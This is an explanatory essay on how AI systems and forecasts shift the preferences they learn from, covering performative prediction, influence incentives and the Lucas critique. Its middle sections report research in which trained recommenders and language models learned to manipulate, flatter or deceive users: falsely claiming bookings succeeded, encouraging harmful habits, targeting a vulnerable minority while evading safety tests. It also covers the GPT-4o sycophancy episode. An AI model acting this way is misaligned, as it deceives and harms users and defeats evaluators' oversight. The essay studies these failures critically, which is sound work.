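Even when a change in preferences is real, a developer has to decide whether to follow it. The most consistent people relied on fewer characteristics as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, or they may have worked out what they thought mattered. A developer would want to ignore the change if it came from tiredness and follow it if it came from reflection, but the choices would look the same either way. Keswani and colleagues therefore suggest also asking people for their reasons.

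A person may also revise a rating because they have learned something. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot in which eight people used a browser extension called BITE for two weeks. It prompted them to rate AI answers on subjects such as homework, shopping and travel straight after each conversation. If they later opened an email on the same subject with many of the same words, the extension showed them the old answer and prompted them to rate it again. Participants rated 71 of 182 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart.

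Participants changed their trust rating for the answer in 40 of the 71 cases, lowering it 32 times and raising it 8 times (p = 0.045). One participant had confidently described a workplace policy to colleagues based on ChatGPT's answer, then learned from one of them that the policy had been repealed.

With only eight participants, the study is more a demonstration of a method than a measurement. The researchers tested five qualities for change, and only the shift in trust was significant at the usual 0.05 level. If the tests were independent and no rating had really shifted, at least one test would reach that level by chance about 23% of the time. Asking people repeatedly may also prompt them to look for faults, and one participant said the surveys had made them more critical of the AI.

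Still, the idea is useful because a later rating can be better informed as well as newer. If readers overestimate how accurate long answers are, asking them again after they have checked the answers would probably correct some of that error, but collecting new first impressions would not.

### When the model changes its own data

A forecast can also change what it forecasts. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a platform that predicts a visitor will like a video and so displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A traffic forecast can instead make itself wrong, because drivers who hear that a road is clear may fill it. Juan Perdomo and colleagues set out a general theory of such cases in 2020, according to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026).

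The theory adds one element to ordinary machine learning, a distribution map D. For each model m that a company might deploy, D(m) gives the data that people would produce once m was in use. Ordinary machine learning assumes that D(m) is the same for every m.

Suppose a platform forecasts how many hours a week its users will spend on cookery videos, and gives cookery more space when the forecast is higher. Average viewing turns out to be

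2 + 0.5 × forecast.

The platform first forecasts 2 hours of viewing and observes 3. It retrains, forecasts 3 and observes 3.5. The table shows the next rounds and a second case where users respond more strongly, with 1.2 in place of 0.5.

| Round | Forecast (0.5) | Actual viewing | Forecast (1.2) | Actual viewing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 7.3 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 3.75 | 7.3 | 10.7 |
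| 4 | 3.75 | 3.88 | 10.7 | 14.9 |

In the first case, the forecast approaches 4 hours. Once it gets there, average viewing is also 4 hours, so retraining changes nothing. A model is stable if it is the best fit to the data that appear when it is in use. The forecast is now exact, but it causes half of the viewing it predicts. If the platform stopped giving cookery extra space, viewing would fall to 2 hours. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) describes accuracy as potentially "a paradoxical notion" in such situations.

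In the second case, each new forecast raises viewing by more than the previous error, so viewing keeps growing. On a real platform, the growth would stop when users ran out of time or interest.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

These letters are unrelated to the earlier ones. The sensitivity ε is the most that the data can move when the model's parameters move by one unit. γ measures how steeply the error rises as the parameters move away from the best fit, and β measures how much the slope of the error can change when a data point moves by one unit. For an error of ½ × (actual − forecast)², both γ and β equal 1. In the example, raising the forecast by 1 moves viewing by 0.5, so ε = 0.5 and the condition holds. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so here it shrinks from 2 to 1 to 0.5.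 If ε were 1.2, the condition would fail.

The theorem has limits in practice. Large neural networks usually don't have the simple bowl-shaped error that γ requires, although later researchers have relaxed this condition. The basic theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data. This fails when people form habits, because the same feed can affect them differently in its second year than in its first. Users who choose their feedback strategically may also respond so abruptly to small changes in the model that no stable model exists.

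Long before machine learning, Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that an influential economic forecast would change the economy and so turn out wrong. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered that at least one forecast will still come true if outcomes have fixed limits and respond to forecasts without sudden jumps. In the cookery example, that forecast is 4. But a forecast that comes true may not be the best one the platform could have made.

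### A stable model may not be the best one

Suppose instead that the forecast determines how many reminders users get. Reminders lead some people to watch more and annoy others into watching less, so the average stays at 4 hours, but individual viewing becomes more varied. Let its standard deviation be half the forecast. The average squared error is then

(4 − forecast)² + (forecast/2)².

Retraining always leads to a forecast of 4, the average, with an error of 4. A forecast of 3.2 misses the average, which adds 0.64 to the error, but it produces fewer reminders. This makes people easier to predict and lowers the rest of the error to 2.56, for a total of 3.2. In the theory's terms, 4 is the stable model and 3.2 is the optimal one, meaning the model with the lowest error once people have responded to it.

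The platform couldn't discover this from its current data. Those data come from users who got the reminders that go with a forecast of 4, and for those users a forecast of 3.2 has an error of 0.64 + 4 = 4.64. A test on recent data would therefore reject the better model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data a stable model produces never contradict it.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that the gap between a stable model and an optimal one can be arbitrarily large. It also describes a case where retraining converges to the model with the highest error.

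Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways for a model to reduce its error: learning, which means fitting people as they are, and steering, which means moving people to where they are easier to predict. In the example, switching from 4 to 3.2 adds 0.64 to the error through worse fit and removes 1.44 through the change in people's behaviour. Steering happens to give users fewer reminders here, but the calculation doesn't take into account whether they are better off.

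### What people would have done without the system

A platform that keeps retraining may eventually predict its users very well, but accurate predictions don't show what they would do without its recommendations. Suppose a music app scores each user's interest in jazz from their history, predicts that the user will listen to jazz for that many hours a month, and recommends jazz accordingly. The predictions are always right, so a user with a score of 10 is predicted to listen for 10 hours and does.

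One explanation is that listening equals the user's interest and the recommendations do nothing. Another is that listening equals 0.5 × interest + 0.5 × prediction. Interest and prediction are always the same number, so both explanations fit every user perfectly, and data from more users would not help to choose between them. But if the app stopped recommending jazz, the user would listen for 10 hours under the first explanation and 5 under the second.

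Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) prove more generally, in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, that if a model always makes the same prediction for people with the same characteristics, researchers can't learn the effect of its predictions from its records without further assumptions. If predictions change outcomes, a model trained under the old predictions will also be wrong under new ones, and its extra squared error grows with the square of the difference between the old and new predictions.

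The most reliable solution is to add some randomness. If the app sometimes gives a user with a score of 10 the recommendations meant for a score of 6, the two explanations imply different amounts of listening. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also found ways to use existing records. If the app recommends jazz only to users above a cutoff, it can compare users just above the cutoff with those just below. If interest affects the prediction in a more complicated way than it directly affects listening, the extra complexity in the listening pattern must come from the prediction. These methods assume that interest and prediction have separate effects that add up, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues advise against using the methods to judge large changes to a model.

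All of these methods require the company to record its predictions along with what people did. The cookery platform could work out its own influence if it had kept its early forecasts. Raising the forecast from 2 to 3 raised viewing from 3 to 3.5, which gives the figure of 0.5 if nothing else changed at the same time. The newest data are best for predicting next month, but the data that reveal the system's influence may be the oldest, collected when that influence was weaker. A platform that discounts or deletes old data loses these early rounds.

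### Why untreated groups become scarce

The cookery platform could also ignore the forecast for a randomly chosen 1% of users. Those users would watch for 2 hours while everyone else watched for 4, and the 2-hour difference would be the effect of the forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe performative power, the largest average change in people's data that a company could cause by choosing among a given set of actions. The comparison group measures the effect of one such action.

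A control group can show only the effects of what the platform withholds from it. The MovieLens experiment withheld recommendations for some films, but the same people saw recommendations for others. If using the site had changed their taste in films generally, the change would have affected both sets of films. To detect such a change, researchers need a comparison group of people who don't use the system at all.

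People who have never used a technology become hard to find as it spreads. In Kirk and colleagues' two-year panel, the number of people who had never used an AI assistant fell from about 103 to about 11. A survey of 103 people can estimate a share to within about 10 percentage points, but with 11 people the margin is about 30. The people who still avoid AI have also chosen to avoid it, so they probably want different things from it than everyone else does.

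Companies can't easily create a new untreated group later, because people who stop using a system may keep what they acquired from it, as X users did after switching off the ranked feed. Companies also have reasons not to withhold a service or deliberately worsen its predictions. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues mention possible harm to users and lost business, and note that regulations prevent lenders from assigning interest rates at random.

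A comparison group is easiest to create before launch. A company could give people access in a random order and compare them with those still waiting. The comparison ends when the last group gets access, so a launch spread over six months can't be used to measure an effect that takes two years to appear. A small group willing to wait longer while others used the system would extend the comparison.

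Recording what people want before they first use a system costs less than keeping a comparison group without access, but it can't replace one. Suppose the share of users who would discuss a personal problem with an AI rises from 30% to 45% over two years, while in a randomly chosen group without access it rises from 30% to 38%. Comparing users only with their earlier answers would put the effect of using the system at 15 points. Subtracting the comparison group's 8-point rise reduces the estimate to 7. That estimate could be too low if some of the comparison group's rise came from friends who use AI.

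Once nearly everyone uses an AI assistant, researchers can still randomly assign people to different ones. This would show, for instance, how the effects of a warm assistant differ from those of a formal one, but it would not reveal any effects they share.

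## Systems rewarded for changing the people they learn from

In Lucas's inflation example, the government misjudges how sellers will respond, but it has no reason to want their tastes to change, because it cares about output, which counts the same whatever sellers think about work. An AI trained on clicks or ratings is scored by the people it affects, so its score goes up if it can make them easier to please. This is an influence incentive, a feature of a training objective that gives a system a higher score for changing people, and it can arise without anyone intending it.

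### Rewards that depend on a changing person

Reinforcement learning problems usually take the form of a Markov decision process. This specifies the situations a system can be in, the actions it can take, the probability that each action leads to each new situation, and a fixed rule for rewarding the results. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, replaced the fixed rule with a family of rules, R_θ. Here θ is a person's state of mind, including tastes, beliefs and emotions. (It is not the θ of Lucas's models.) The system's actions can change θ as well as the outside world, so the model has to specify

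P(next situation, next θ | current situation, current θ, action).

They call this a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. In their main example, an AI can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially rates seeing them at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates seeing them at +100. If the AI then does nothing, he returns to his original state. For simplicity, let doing nothing always score 0.

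Suppose the AI's score is the total of Bob's ratings, each given as he is at the time. Showing him conspiracy theories at every one of H steps then scores

−100 + 100 × (H − 1).

This comes to −100 for one step, 0 for two and 100 for three. The optimal system therefore always shows them when there are more than two steps, even though Bob objected at the start. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning to maximise total engagement have roughly this objective, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment.

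In the earlier examples, developers went wrong because they lacked information, such as which tastes and beliefs lay behind a choice. Here the developer knows everything about Bob, including how he changes. The original Bob wants the AI never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he becomes a believer, while the converted Bob wants it always to show them. The AI can't do what is best according to both, so someone has to decide whose preferences count.

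Most people would side with the original Bob, but that choice doesn't follow from the numbers. Suppose someone who hates exercise rates a first gym session at −100 and, once fit, rates every further session at +100. The mathematics is the same as in Bob's case, yet many people would side with the later self. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the formal structure alone sometimes can't determine which influence is acceptable.

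### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose judgement counts. The table applies them to Bob over five steps, starting from his original state.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Score for always showing conspiracy theories | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob at each step | 300 | Show |
| Final reward | Bob at the end | 500 | Show |
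| Initial reward | Bob at the start | −500 | Do nothing |
| Natural shifts | Bob as he would have been without the AI | −500 | Do nothing |
| Constrained real-time | Bob at each step, but the AI must not alter how he develops | Ruled out | Do nothing |
| Myopic | Bob now, ignoring later steps | −100 for the first step | Do nothing |
| Privileged | Whichever Bob the designer picks | −500 or 500 | Depends on the pick |
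| ParetoUD | Every Bob the AI could produce | Ruled out | Do nothing |

Final reward creates an even stronger incentive to influence people than real-time reward, because the total leaves out the original Bob's objection. A single step is enough to make converting him worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues think this resembles the usual form of RLHF, in which people judge a response after reading it. If reading a response persuades a rater to drop a correct doubt, the rater scores the response without that doubt.

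Initial reward is the closest match to preferences learned before deployment. If the developer freezes the reward model, later changes in what users want don't affect the score, so the system gains nothing directly by changing their minds. This solves the problem, at least for the original Bob.

But suppose the developer had measured Bob's preferences just after he became a conspiracy theorist. The frozen model would give +100 for every conspiracy theory, whatever Bob thinks. If he returned to his original state, the optimal system would convert him again. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Their example is a therapy chatbot trained on the preferences of Charlie, who currently endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would keep encouraging these patterns even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them.

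Refitting the reward model doesn't necessarily help. Once the system has kept Bob a conspiracy theorist, he will tell the developer that he wants more conspiracy theories, so the new model will match the old one. This is like the stable models that retraining converges to, which fit the data that their own use produces.

A system scored by a person's initial preferences can also push the person away from those preferences. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that serves his initial ambition gets him to become a poet and keeps him at it, even though he then rates every step at −10.

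The natural-shifts objective avoids some lock-in. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer meets him, he would return to his original state without the AI, so the original Bob's judgement counts from then on. The system would still make Derek a poet under this objective, because he would have kept his ambition without the AI. The objective also does not reward the system for helping someone develop better preferences than they would have reached alone. The constrained version rules out all influence, which protects Derek but also prevents the system from doing most of what a good teacher does.

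A myopic system can't sacrifice today's score to make the user easier to please tomorrow. It can still do harm in a single step, as clickbait does. The privileged objective works well if the designer picks the right version of the person, but the original problem was how to choose that version.

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, allows the AI to act only if every version of the person that it could bring about would consider the result at least as good as having no AI. Among the ways of acting that pass, it picks one that can't be improved for any version without making another worse off. A language tutor might pass if both the beginner and the fluent speaker are glad of the lessons. For Bob, only doing nothing passes. The rule also gets stricter as systems become more capable, because an AI that can change people in more ways can produce more versions of them, any of which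 could rule out an action.

### How far ahead the system looks

Some researchers have proposed removing influence incentives by keeping systems short-sighted, while others have proposed making them far-sighted. Carroll and colleagues show that either can be right. A system that looks one step ahead can't discover a plan that takes ten. Even when it can influence someone, it may not look far enough ahead for the gains to outweigh the initial loss. If the converted Bob rated each conspiracy theory at only +1, recovering the initial loss of 100 would take another 100 steps.

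They prove a general version of this for cases with two states of mind and an irreversible change between them. If the best average rating after the change is higher than the best without it, a system that maximises real-time reward over a long enough period will always cause the change. The gain continues after the change, so it eventually outweighs the one-time initial loss of reward.

A longer planning horizon can discourage clickbait. Suppose an ordinary article scores 5 and clickbait scores 8, but after one piece of clickbait the reader trusts the site less and rates everything at 3. A system that looks one step ahead chooses clickbait. Over ten steps, though, clickbait scores 8 + 9 × 3 = 35 and ordinary articles score 50. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. A company that lengthens the horizon to avoid clickbait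 may also reward the system for slower kinds of influence.

### Replies

Carroll and colleagues chose all these tiny examples to make each objective fail. They show that each objective can either encourage harmful influence or be too cautious to be useful, but not how often such cases arise in real systems. If most of what people ask of an assistant would please all their possible selves, the disagreement will rarely matter.

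Carroll and colleagues are "cautiously optimistic". People help friends, pupils and patients whose preferences are changing, and usually do so acceptably without a theory of which self's preferences should count. Societies also hold elections despite proofs that no method of combining people's preferences meets every reasonable condition. On this view, developers should look for acceptable compromises rather than an optimal answer.

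I think this is arguably the best reply, because it lowers the standard to one that people already meet. It is weaker when applied to training. A teacher who slightly misjudges what a pupil will later endorse can notice and pull back, but an optimiser given the same slightly wrong objective will search for whatever scores highest on it. The teacher also affects only a few dozen pupils a year.

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that developers should aim to govern how an AI shapes people's preferences over time instead of trying to satisfy fixed ones. They divide preferences into layers, from passing wants to practical goals, identity and lasting values. They want changes in preferences to be coherent, well informed and endorsed by the person on reflection. They also want the changes to leave the person more capable and to stay within limits that guard against manipulation.

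*Constructive Alignment* makes the last condition precise by comparing people's preferences under the AI with those under a baseline, such as minimal intervention. It sets a maximum shift for each step and a budget for the total shift. In Dean and Morgenstern's model of drifting preferences, one recommendation moved a user by about 2.3 degrees, so a limit of 1 degree per step would rule it out. But the limit would slow down someone learning from good evidence just as much as someone being misled. A developer also has to choose the baseline, the budget and the distance measure, and each choice partly determines which changes are acceptable.

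*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* extends the question from one user to populations, whose norms can drift, change between generations or shift abruptly. With a population, the developer has to choose between different people as well as between one person's earlier and later selves.

### Simulated recommenders

A system can have an incentive to influence people without acting on it. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) defines the two separately. Tampering with users is "learnable" if a recommender can affect their interests and would get more reward by doing so. A recommender "exploits" tampering only if it makes at least one recommendation that it wouldn't have made if it had been trained the same way in a world where recommendations didn't change interests.

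Kasirzadeh and Evans tested for the second in a small simulation. A recommender made 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. The simulation assumed that seeing articles from the opposing side makes people more attached to their own, raising their chance of clicking on their own side's articles to as much as 75%.

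Always recommending left-wing articles would earn 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks on average if nothing else changed. Suppose that showing eight right-wing articles first is enough to raise the user's chance of clicking a left-wing article to the 75% limit. Those eight earn 0.8 clicks and the remaining 22 articles, all left-wing, earn 16.5, for a total of 17.3. The recommender found a strategy of this kind and used it on every simulated user except the centrist. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session working out the user's politics and much of the second quarter showing articles from the opposing side, then switched to the user's own side.

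The simulation used a simple learning method that provably finds the best strategy, so it shows which strategy earns the most reward under the assumed rule for how users polarise. Kasirzadeh and Evans based that rule on research into social media but simplified it greatly. The field experiments described earlier give little reason to expect real users to change so much within 30 articles.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose preferences drift towards those they expect to be easy to satisfy. Users with certain preferences also chose more predictably, which made them more profitable. The researchers compared a short-sighted recommender with one that maximised engagement over the whole session, then penalised the second for shifting users' preferences. The table gives three scores for the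 items that users chose.

| Judged by | Short-sighted | Long-term | Long-term, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender looks best on engagement, the only row a company would normally see. But what users ended up choosing was worth almost nothing when judged by their initial preferences. Even the short-sighted recommender moved users in the same direction, though less far.

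The penalised recommender did much better on the last two rows, as expected, because the penalty was built from those two scores. Its engagement was 30% lower than the long-term recommender's. Carroll and colleagues call this a slight loss, but a company that sells advertising might disagree. They also say that they designed the simulation so that a recommender would act on its incentive, and that real settings may differ. Both simulations are now mainly of historical interest, but they showed that ordinary training can produce such strategies if people respond as assumed.

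### Language models and simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) extended the question to language models in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Language models produced these ratings, and in most settings the rater was Llama-3-8B-Instruct itself.

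The simulated users asked for four kinds of help. In therapy-style chats, some wanted approval for harmful habits, and the model learned to encourage those habits. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to tell users the booking had gone through, or to talk them out of the trip. With political questions, it learned to agree strongly with even extreme views. When users were unsure about trying something harmful, such as smoking, it learned to give advice that left out the risks. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training.

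Only the last case clearly rewards the model for changing what a person does next. The simulated users who took the harmful advice had a good experience and then rated the rest of the conversation more highly. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic. In the therapy chats and political questions, the model exploited wishes that users already had, and in the booking case it gave them a false belief. All four failures are serious, but the first three could happen even if users' tastes never changed.

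In another test of the therapy chats, only 2% of users rewarded harmful answers. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and behaved well with everyone else. To see why training would produce this behaviour, suppose that a harmful answer raises approval by 0.5 with these users and lowers it by 0.5 with all the others. Giving it to everyone would lower average approval by 0.48. Giving it only to the 2% would raise the average by 0.01, a change too small to show up in most company-wide statistics.

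Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the problem too. When Williams and colleagues mixed in safety data, the model did better on those tests but remained harmful in the therapy chats. They also used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some cases, but in the booking task the model stopped lying that bookings had succeeded and instead discouraged people from booking, which is harder to detect.

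No real person took part, partly because training a model to manipulate real users would be unethical. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 user study by Wen and colleagues, in which models trained with RLHF learned to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions. The study supports the idea that models can learn to exploit human judges, but it concerns people misjudging whether answers are correct, not changes in what people want.

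Most conversations in the experiments lasted only one or two turns. Training on conversations of up to ten turns was unstable and produced no more harm than training on shorter ones. This was a limit of the method in 2024, but developers now train models on much longer tasks, so the lack of additional harm offers little reassurance.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

The best-documented case in a deployed assistant started on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement, says 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The company changed the model's standing instructions on the evening of 27 April and began withdrawing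 the update the next day.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including to memory and data freshness, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It calls this an early assessment and says that each change had looked beneficial on its own. The account therefore suggests that user ratings contributed, but doesn't separate their effect from that of the other changes.

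Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went with the users' response, which it later called the wrong decision. We would expect this if the people who evaluate a model are also the people it has learned to please.

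In the first statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In Carroll and colleagues' terms, the objective was too myopic. But rewarding the model for satisfaction over several months instead would create the same incentive that led the optimal system to convert Bob.

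In the episode, a deployed assistant became more sycophantic after a company gave more weight to users' approval. This doesn't show that the assistant changed anyone's preferences, or that training had rewarded it for doing so. People who already like agreement would give flattering answers a thumbs-up even if the flattery didn't change them. Flattery learned this way isn't exploitation by Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition, because the same training would have produced it even if answers never changed people. The human trials of sycophantic assistants found effects on users, but they didn't test whether those effects had earned the assistants higher scores in training.

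### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Later research has complicated the view that RLHF makes models sycophantic. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier Anthropic analysis of human comparisons, which found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which response people preferred. A reward model could therefore learn to favour agreement from data collected before anyone used the final assistant.

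The usual test, however, counts how often a model changes its answer when a user disagrees. Suppose one model favours its answer by 2 points and another by 0.5, and a user's objection reduces each margin by 1 point. Only the second model changes its answer, although the objection had the same effect on both. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* argues that the later stages of training mostly change how strongly a model favours its answers, and that this partly explains why studies disagree about RLHF.

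*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that it is often unclear whether the learned reward, the optimisation method or both are responsible for sycophancy. It describes how biased comparisons lead to a biased reward and then to a more agreeable model. Its remedy keeps the model as close as possible to what ordinary training would produce, while preventing any increase in agreement with users' stated views. This could reduce flattery, but a model can influence people in many ways without agreeing with them.

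Meta has published an unusually detailed account of training for engagement. *CharacterFlywheel*, by Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), describes 15 versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They tested eight public versions for a week each, and seven of the eight increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

Nie and colleagues also found that models trained to predict a thumbs-up were unsuitable as a direct reward. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries and flattery are common, and seldom gave one to a clarifying question. A system trained on this signal would learn to flatter users and avoid asking clarifying questions. The team instead relied mainly on comparisons by trained annotators, and used the predicted thumbs-up only to help select training examples. But in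 version 12, the reward model scored the new replies higher 70.7% of the time while real engagement fell. The team then capped that rate at 65% for later versions.

Their reward models also became outdated quickly. One trained on comparisons up to September 2024 agreed with annotators 72.5% of the time on that month's batch, but only 56% to 58% of the time on the next three batches, where guessing would give 50%. The drop more likely came from replies or conversations unlike those in the model's training data than from a rapid change in annotators' preferences. A model trained on all the batches agreed with annotators about 74% of the time on each of them. If annotators had reversed their tastes, it would have been hard to fit a single model to both the old and the new comparisons.

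Each reply was scored separately, which seems myopic, but the company also judged whole versions by a week of engagement. A version that made people want to come back more would have done better in that test. Repeatedly keeping the winning versions could therefore favour influence that the rewards for individual replies had not encouraged. Nie and colleagues don't report whether this happened. A seven-day rise in use can't show whether a character met an existing wish for company or strengthened it.

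AI systems' ability to influence people is also growing, though perhaps slowly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study in which each tenfold increase in training computation raised persuasiveness by about 1.8 percentage points. Other studies found that training models directly on whether they had convinced people made them more persuasive. The report says that RLHF may reward models for manipulating users, and that there is limited evidence on how large the effects will be.

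A company could test whether its system exploits its influence on users by training two versions. It would reward the first for a user's satisfaction over the following months. It would base the later part of the second version's reward on similar users who had not received the same answers, so changing a user would not increase that reward. If the two versions then treated the same new users differently, the first would have learned to increase its reward by changing people. The company would still have to find out how the first version changed them, since it might have learned to teach them something useful. Neither OpenAI's account nor Meta's reports such a comparison.

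## Whether modelling underlying causes solves the problem

A developer who wants to predict how people will respond to a new recommender or assistant could do what economists did after Lucas and model people's tastes, beliefs and constraints instead of fitting relations to their past behaviour. Economists have been building such structural models for about fifty years. They have also tested whether the older fitted relations failed as Lucas expected, and whether the newer models predicted better.

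### Did the old relations break down?

In *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, Ericsson and Irons (1995) collected every article in a large citation index that cited Lucas's essay and recorded the evidence each one gave. They found almost none that supported the critique with data.

The usual test checks whether a relation fitted to people's behaviour changed when a government changed its rule, as it should have if people look ahead as Lucas assumed. When Ericsson and Irons applied the test to the amount of money that people in Britain hold, the relation did not change, and they cite many studies of other relations with similar results. *An empirical critique of the Lucas critique* (2000), a statistical summary of the literature, found that support for Lucas's critique disappeared once it discounted models with a questionable specification. In 1999 Estrella and Fuhrer reported that some forward-looking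 models might be less stable than backward-looking ones, which also fitted the data better.

Most economists went on believing the critique anyway. Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, tried to explain the puzzle by applying the test to a model economy in which the critique matters a good deal. The test failed to detect this in small samples, which are all that economists usually have.

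Lucas's inflation example shows how this can happen. When the general price level became more erratic, the slope of the line relating output to inflation fell from 0.5 to 0.25. Suppose an economist has 20 years of data from before the change and 20 from after, and that other influences typically move output by 1.5% a year. The estimated fall in the slope has a standard error of about 0.39, which is larger than the fall. A test at the usual 5% level would detect the change about one time in ten. The economist would need about 380 years of data both before and after the change to detect it four times in five.

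Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, also found that common versions of the test assume the random fluctuations around the fitted relation are equally large before and after the change, although a new policy can alter these too. The US Federal Reserve responded only weakly to inflation in the 1970s and much more strongly from about 1980, and the economy then became steadier. When Lubik and Surico simulated a policy shift of roughly this size, the standard tests tended to miss the resulting change in the fitted relations, but detected it once the drop in volatility was taken into account. The same correction reversed the test result on actual US data.

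The simulations assume an economy in which Lucas is right, so only the result from actual data is evidence that he was right. Even in the actual data, the relations may have changed around 1980 for reasons unrelated to the Federal Reserve. The studies that found no breakdown are therefore weak evidence of stability, but economists also lack strong evidence that policy changes have often caused breakdowns.

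### Structural parameters that drift

Many structural models assume that a fixed share of firms can change their prices each quarter, regardless of when each firm last did so. If the share is 25%, prices last four quarters on average. Economists treat this share as structural, so they hold it fixed when they simulate a new policy.

Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez (2007), in *How Structural Are Structural Parameters?*, estimated a model in which structural parameters could drift and people took the drift into account. They found strong evidence that the parameters had changed over the period they studied. They also found that the pricing parameters moved with inflation, which made them doubt models that assume a fixed share of firms can change their prices in each period.

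We would expect this if firms choose when to change their prices. With inflation at 2% a year, a price set a year ago is about 2% too low, and the firm may not bother to change it. With inflation at 10%, the same price is about 9% too low, so firms have good reason to change prices more often. A policy that lowers inflation would then change the share that the model holds fixed. *Criticizing the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, 2015) reports that economists constantly attack this assumption, and a similar one about long-term wage contracts, arguing that neither would survive a change of policy.

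AI developers would face the same risk. In the Kenyan lending study, the difficulty of faking a phone call looked like a structural parameter, but it would drop sharply if somebody started selling an app that fakes calls. Even if a parameter is structural in a theory, developers need separate evidence that it stays fixed in practice.

### Forecasting passengers for a new railway

A more direct test of a structural model is to predict the effect of something new and then compare the prediction with what happens. In the early 1970s, the San Francisco area was building an electric railway called Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART). Before it opened, the economist Daniel McFadden wanted to forecast how many people would use it, though the records of past trips included no BART trips.

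McFadden's team asked people how they travelled and modelled how they weighed factors such as cost, waiting time and walking time. The model extended Bradley–Terry from two options to several. The team could then describe BART in the same terms as the existing options and calculate how many people would choose it. Officials forecast that BART would carry about 15% of trips to work, while McFadden's team forecast 6.3%. The actual figure in 1975 was 6.2%, according to McFadden's account in ACCESS Magazine (2002).

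*A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test of Disaggregate Travel Demand Models* (Train, 1977) tested another model of this type, fitted to 771 workers before BART opened. The table compares the two forecasts with how people in each study's sample actually travelled to work.

| | McFadden's forecast | Actual | Train's forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, alone | 55.8% | 59.9% | 53.2% | 59.5% |
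| Shared car | 22.9% | 21.7% | 21.0% | 21.6% |
| Bus | 14.9% | 12.2% | 13.6% | 12.1% |
| BART | 6.3% | 6.2% | 12.3% | 6.8% |

The near-perfect forecast of 6.3% was partly luck. McFadden admitted in ACCESS Magazine that the team had to some extent been "right for the wrong reasons". It had overestimated how willing people were to walk to public transport, and so underestimated how much reaching a station by car or bus would matter. The errors didn't cancel in Train's model, which predicted that 7.5% of workers would walk to a station and take BART, when only 0.6% did.

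Train looked into several possible causes. One was that the model treated bus and rail as unrelated options when they are close substitutes. Two models without this flaw still overestimated the use of public transport by 35% and 22%, compared with 37% for the original. Another was that the model's walking times to bus stops were probably too short. Train also found that an unmeasured factor made people less likely to walk to BART than to a bus. Since only BART had this feature, data on buses could not have revealed it. Kalouptsidi and colleagues identified this difficulty with new options.

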